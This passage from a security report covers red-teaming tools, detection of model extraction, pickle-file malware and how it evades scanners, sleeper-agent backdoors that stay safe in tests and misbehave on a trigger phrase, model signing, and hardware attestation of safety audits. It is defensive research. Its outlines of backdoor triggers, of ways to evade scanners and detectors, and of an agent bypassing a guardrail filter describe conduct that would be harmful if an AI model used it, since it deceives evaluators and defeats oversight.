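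garak is designed for exploration and discovery, not for certifying models. Its keyword detectors recognise only known problems. It also includes a trained attacker that writes new prompts in response to the target's replies, so automatic tests need not be limited to a list of old attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red takes this idea further.

Which side is right depends on how closely future attacks will resemble those in the test. Opportunists who copy prompts from the internet will use similar attacks, so a low success rate is useful evidence about them. Someone who wants one law firm's files can study the assistant and write a new attack. PromptArmor's recent *FrontierBreach* says that its benchmark is the only known one with any successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor makes security tools and has a commercial interest in this claim, but if the claim is true, a perfect score on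 every other benchmark did not mean that the model was safe.

A scan is most useful for comparing versions. The company behind the assistant could run the same probes whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a filter, and investigate any increase in failures. It would then need people or an adaptive program to attack the complete assistant, with a stated number of attempts and full knowledge of its defences. Some attacks will probably still succeed, so the company should also restrict what the assistant can do, for example by requiring a lawyer to approve each email to a new address.

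### Detecting model extraction

A scanner tests a model before release, but model extraction has to be detected while customers are using the service, when each request may look harmless. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, is also a normal way to make a smaller model. Fortune (2026) noted that it is hard to say where improper copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

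In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

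The more than 16 million exchanges average only about 700 per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. Signs of extraction include thousands of similar prompts about one narrow ability, the same payment method on several accounts, and requests that arrive at coordinated times. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning step by step, because such text is valuable for training. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms.

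An extractor can evade these checks by making its traffic look less uniform. Anthropic describes resellers that spread requests over many accounts and several cloud platforms, mix them with unrelated customers' requests, and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Extractors also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

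Anthropic did not report how many campaigns its detectors miss or how many honest customers they flag. The number of honest customers flagged could be large. Suppose a service has 5 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 49,800 honest ones, so roughly 70% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Evidence that links accounts to each other can reduce these errors, and a provider can ask for more proof of identity before it bans anyone.

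Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for copying it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that flag requests related to distillation. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the service can refuse such a request or pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. When a request is passed on, an extractor collects training data from the weaker model, and a wrongly flagged customer may get a weaker answer instead of losing an account.

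The operator of a service that hides prompts can compare only volume, timing and payment. If the service also hides who is asking, as Apple's does, detection has to rely on software inside the protected area or on limiting the number of requests per credential.

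## Checking that what was tested is what runs

A team can scan a model, attack it for weeks and fix what it finds, then deploy a different file by mistake. Its test results would then reveal little about the version customers use. A model file passes through several hands between training and the GPU, and someone could change it at each stage:

| Stage | Possible change | Check that can reveal it |
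|---|---|---|
| The developer finishes training | An insider alters the weights before release | Signature made straight after training |
| A third party converts the weights to a smaller format | The converter changes some weights | Repeating the conversion |
| A sharing site hosts the files | An intruder replaces a file or adds code | Signature, file scan |
| A company stores its download | An administrator swaps the file after the scan | Hash check just before loading |
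| The server starts the model | The server loads a different template or instructions | Hashes in the attestation report |
| The service answers questions | The provider uses a cheaper model | Attestation report from the machine that answers |

The last kind of swap is a practical concern. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer official models and appeared in 187 research papers. Statistical tests can compare a service's answers with those of a reference model, and a large difference suggests a swap. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that attacking the service with test prompts cannot confirm that it runs the expected version.

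### Code inside a model file

Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter carries out the instructions. Most only put numbers and text on a stack of temporary values, but one can fetch a Python function by name, and another calls that function with values from the stack.

- A normal file fetches a function that assembles a table of weights, puts the table's size and data on the stack, and calls the function.
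- A malicious file fetches a function that runs operating system commands, puts a command on the stack, and calls the function.

The interpreter handles both files in the same way, so the attacker's command runs before the model has answered a single question.

The safetensors format stores no executable instructions. A file starts with a header that lists each table's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the rest is raw numbers. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte weights must take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can check the header against the file and then copy the numbers into memory.

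A bug in the loader could still give an attacker access, and files that accompany the weights can contain code. GGUF, a data-only format popular for running models on personal computers, can include a chat template, and SGLang processed chat templates without a sandbox.

Pickle is still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 30, 2026. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

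### How scanners find malicious files

Static scanners read a model file without running it. ModelScan looks for functions on a list of forbidden functions, while Fickling flags any function not on a short list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both kinds of list.

Dynamic scanners such as ModelTracer load the file and monitor the system calls this triggers. They can catch attacks that static scanners miss, but they have to run the attacker's code, so they need a sandbox.

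A function's name is often not enough to identify an attack. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in the survey "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them and found them all harmless. Most were image-detection models that used getattr, a function that both attackers and ordinary programs use to fetch part of an object.

Their scanner, DITTO, therefore examines how a file uses each function. It follows the pickle instructions but only records the risky calls instead of making them. It then discards the routine steps and asks a language model whether the remaining ones look like normal loading. The researchers compared it with three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

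| Scanner | Files it could analyse | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The two right-hand columns count only the files each scanner could analyse, so ModelScan's figures leave out a fifth of the collection. DITTO's result depends on its language model. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default DeepSeek model, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also hide text in the file to mislead the language model, though one such attempt against DITTO failed in a preliminary test.

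ModelTracer found 14 malicious models among 12,793. At DITTO's rate, a scan of that collection would produce about 90 false alarms.

Attackers have repeatedly found ways around scanners. Some scanners read only the first pickle in a file that contained several, until their developers fixed this. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a file that could write to the disk without alerting ModelScan, because it used a library function missing from ModelScan's list of forbidden functions. The researchers reported the problem to ModelScan's developers.

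*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested three new attacks on ten scanners. The most successful attack, which hides harmful code behind the name of a trusted function, had an evasion rate of 63%. It also defeated PyTorch's restricted loader, which is on by default and permits only listed functions. The researchers proposed changes that made the loader and Fickling more accurate.

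DITTO may not detect this attack, despite its perfect detection score. It treats the functions on PyTorch's list as safe, and its developers built its test set from earlier attacks and two they had discovered.

A company can avoid most of these problems by refusing pickle files. Restricted loaders are less drastic, but they also block some legitimate models. One such loader, PickleBall, could not load 51 of 252 harmless models.

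### Harmful behaviour in a clean file

A safetensors file can pass every scan and still contain a model trained to misbehave, because the file holds only numbers and the harmful behaviour depends on their values. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier research on "sleeper agents", models trained to be helpful during evaluation and harmful in deployment. The trigger for the harmful behaviour could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation).

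The law firms' assistant might, for example, email a contract to an attacker only when the text contains a certain phrase. A four-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possibilities. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 317 years.

Current tools can detect some hidden behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a detector that compares the meaning of a model's answers with a safe baseline and tests the model on questions with known answers. It was 92.5% accurate on a known backdoored model, with no false alarms, so all its errors were missed cases. If half the test cases were harmful, it missed 15% of them. A detector that relies on a model's answers also can't detect the behaviour until something has triggered it.

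Other methods examine the numbers a model computes internally. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on hidden tool calls in agents with downloadable weights, cites 2024 research by Anthropic, which found that simple classifiers applied to these numbers could catch sleeper agents. However, Anthropic had trained those models itself and knew what to look for. No current tool can show that an unfamiliar model has no hidden behaviour, so a company also needs to know who made the model and whether anyone has changed it since.

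### Signatures, build records and public logs

A model usually consists of many files, including several files of weights, a tokenizer, settings and a chat template. The OpenSSF Model Signing standard covers them all with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the publisher makes a manifest, which lists every file and its hash, and then signs the manifest:

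manifest = (name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

The user checks the manifest's signature with the publisher's public key, then hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. If someone has changed even one word of the chat template, the template's hash no longer matches. If the attacker also edits the manifest, the signature check fails. The user should also reject any file the manifest doesn't list, because the server might load it.

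Hashing files separately lets a computer process several at once, which helps with large models. At two gigabytes per second, hashing one terabyte takes more than eight minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the GPU, and notes that a model needs new hashes and a new signature each time it is converted.

Publishers often sign only some of the files in a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that changes the unsigned templates around signed weights. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent this attack, but few publishers on open sharing sites do so.

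Anyone who steals a publisher's signing key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by issuing a short-lived certificate after the publisher logs in with an existing account. It records each signature in a public log called Rekor.

A public log of this kind stores its entries in a tree of hashes. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single value at the top. To prove that one entry is among a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If a law firm accepted only logged versions of a model, a publisher that wanted to give that firm an altered version would have to log it, where outsiders could notice it.

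A build record describes how someone made a file. SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, covers the builder's identity, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Neither SLSA nor Sigstore records which site delivered the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file hosted on two sites has the same signature on both.

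| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature over all files | The signer approved these exact files | Whether the model is safe |
| Signed build record | The builder says it used these inputs and steps | Whether the builder was honest |
| Reproducible build | The published source produces this exact file | Whether the source has flaws |
| Public log | The signer's record is open to everyone | Whether anyone has examined it |
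| Signed test result | The signer reports this score for these files | Whether the test took place as described |

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature just before loading the model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle have adopted the signing standard. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up the check by hand on the machines that serve models.

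### Repeating a conversion

Many people run a compressed copy of a model, in which each weight takes up about four bits instead of 16. A third party often makes this copy, so the original developer's signature does not cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but this proves only who made it. A dishonest third party could tamper with the weights and sign the result.

For ordinary software, anyone can check such a claim with a reproducible build. Debian, a version of Linux, can rebuild more than 96% of its packages bit for bit. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) looked for the equivalent in 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories. The source weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, but none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly.

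One of the missing details is when the computer rounds. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the computer rounds this before subtracting, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. If it combines the two operations and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001. Compilers choose differently for different processors, and the tiny difference can change the stored weights.

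The other missing detail was how many bits the converter had used for each part of the model. Once Liu and Tsai supplied both details, they exactly reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories on an ordinary Intel-type processor. One compiler setting removed the rounding differences for the main formats they tested, and in one test it had no measurable effect on quality. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem with little effort, but they would also have to publish the calibration data, because recalculating it for one model changed 141 of its 335 tables of weights.

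An exact match shows that whoever converted the weights did so honestly, but the original developer may still have been dishonest. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly after an honest conversion. Testers should therefore run safety tests on the compressed copy if that is what will run.

### Matching a test result to a running model

A TEE can link a test result to a running model because the hardware signs the hashes in its attestation report. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that does this. The company behind the law firms' assistant could use it with an outside auditor:

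1. The company and the auditor check the attestation report of a TEE set up for testing. The company sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The TEE runs the test and signs a certificate with the score and the hashes of the weights, test program and questions. The auditor adds the certificate to a public log.
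3. The company starts the assistant in another TEE. Its inference server, whose code is public, hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the result in its attestation report.
4. The lawyer's software requests a fresh report, checks the signature, and compares the server's measurement with the public code.
5. The software compares the weights' hash in the report with the one in the certificate. If they match, it encrypts the lawyer's question for that TEE and sends it.

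Suppose the certificate gives the weights' hash as 4c71 (real hashes are much longer), and the company later deploys a retrained model whose hash is e09b. The server reports e09b, so the lawyer's software sends nothing. To make the server report 4c71 anyway, the company would have to change the server's code, and step 4 would reveal the change. The server has to hash the copy of the weights in its protected memory. If it hashed the file on the host's disk and then read the file again to load it, the host could swap the file between the two reads.

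A company may want to keep the server's code secret as well. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, adds a TEE that compiles the code and another that tests it for flaws. They produce two certificates, which the user compares with the measurement m of the running program:

build certificate: (h_S, h_C, m_B)

audit certificate: (h_S, h_C, test settings, result)

Here h_S is the hash of the secret source code, h_C is the hash of the build settings, and m_B is the measurement of the finished program. If both certificates have the same h_S and h_C, and m = m_B, the running program came from the source code that passed the test. The user never sees that code, but the programs that compile and test it must be public. Imamura built a small prototype of the testing part, which checks Python scripts for security problems inside an SGX enclave.

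A developer can still run many tests and publish only the good results. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). Imamura advises users to specify the tests they require. Recording each run in the log before it starts would also expose the failures.

The certificates depend on the hardware that signed them. A developer who owned the test machine could use the TEE.fail attack to extract its signing key and certify a false score, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the test. If the chip maker later withdraws trust from the firmware version used in the test, the certificate becomes invalid and someone has to repeat the test.

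### Safety tests run inside a TEE

Schnabl and colleagues tried their design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which isolate programs on a CPU but cannot use a GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the cost with ordinary machines:

| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CPU with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
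| Ordinary CPU, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but its own prices show that this is the ratio between the ordinary CPU and the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. A GPU with confidential computing should avoid most of this gap, which comes mainly from using a CPU.

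The compressed model also answered fewer general-knowledge questions correctly, 51.4% compared with 58.9%. The design lets a developer test a compressed model as an approximation of the full one. This is risky because the two can behave differently, and an attacker can make them do so.

*Double Blind Evals* describes a later pilot in which AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 GPU with TDX. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google did not see the prompts, and AVERI did not receive the model's weights. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own private prompts.

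The paper cites Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead. Wang and colleagues measured a higher overhead in their H100 tests, but this would matter little for an occasional test. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

AVERI still had to trust Google because some of Google's code remained secret, outsiders could not exactly reproduce the operating system image, and a Google service checked the attestation report. The procedure also ends when the test machine shuts down. A user of the public Gemini service would need an attestation report from that service to know that it runs the same weights.

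Attestation can also show that a safety filter is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an agent and an open-source filter in a Nitro enclave, which signs each answer to prove that the filter ran. The user's check caught every simulated attempt to change the filter, the answer or the attestation report. The system was 34% slower on average, and its machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

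However, the filter itself caught only 54% of the unsafe content in one test. A dishonest developer could also study its public code to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. The attestation report also could not cover the weights of the agent's language model, because the model ran on an outside service.

### Settings, software flaws and closed firmware

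The same weights can behave differently with different instructions. Suppose an auditor tests the assistant with a system prompt that requires it to ask a lawyer before sending email. If the company later deletes that requirement, the hash of the weights stays the same. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses this by signing the model's hash together with the system prompt, the input and the output. For an agent, the certificate should also cover the chat template, filters and tool permissions, and the auditor would have to repeat the test if any of these changed. No certificate can list in advance every document the assistant will read, so prompt injection remains possible.

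Attested software can also have flaws, as the SGLang server at NEAR AI did, and matching hashes do not reveal them. The measurement may not cover all the code. Imamura notes that a library supplied at run time can change without changing the application's hash, so the platform has to measure it separately. In the filter system, the developer loads the agent after the measurement, and an agent that could run commands inside the enclave might bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to text instructions.

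The lowest layer is the processor's firmware, much of which outsiders cannot inspect. *Double Blind Evals* argues that this poses a limited risk, because every customer gets the same firmware and a cloud provider cannot prepare a special version for one victim. A flaw in the current version would still affect every customer, and outside researchers can look for it only by studying the compiled code or the chip's behaviour.
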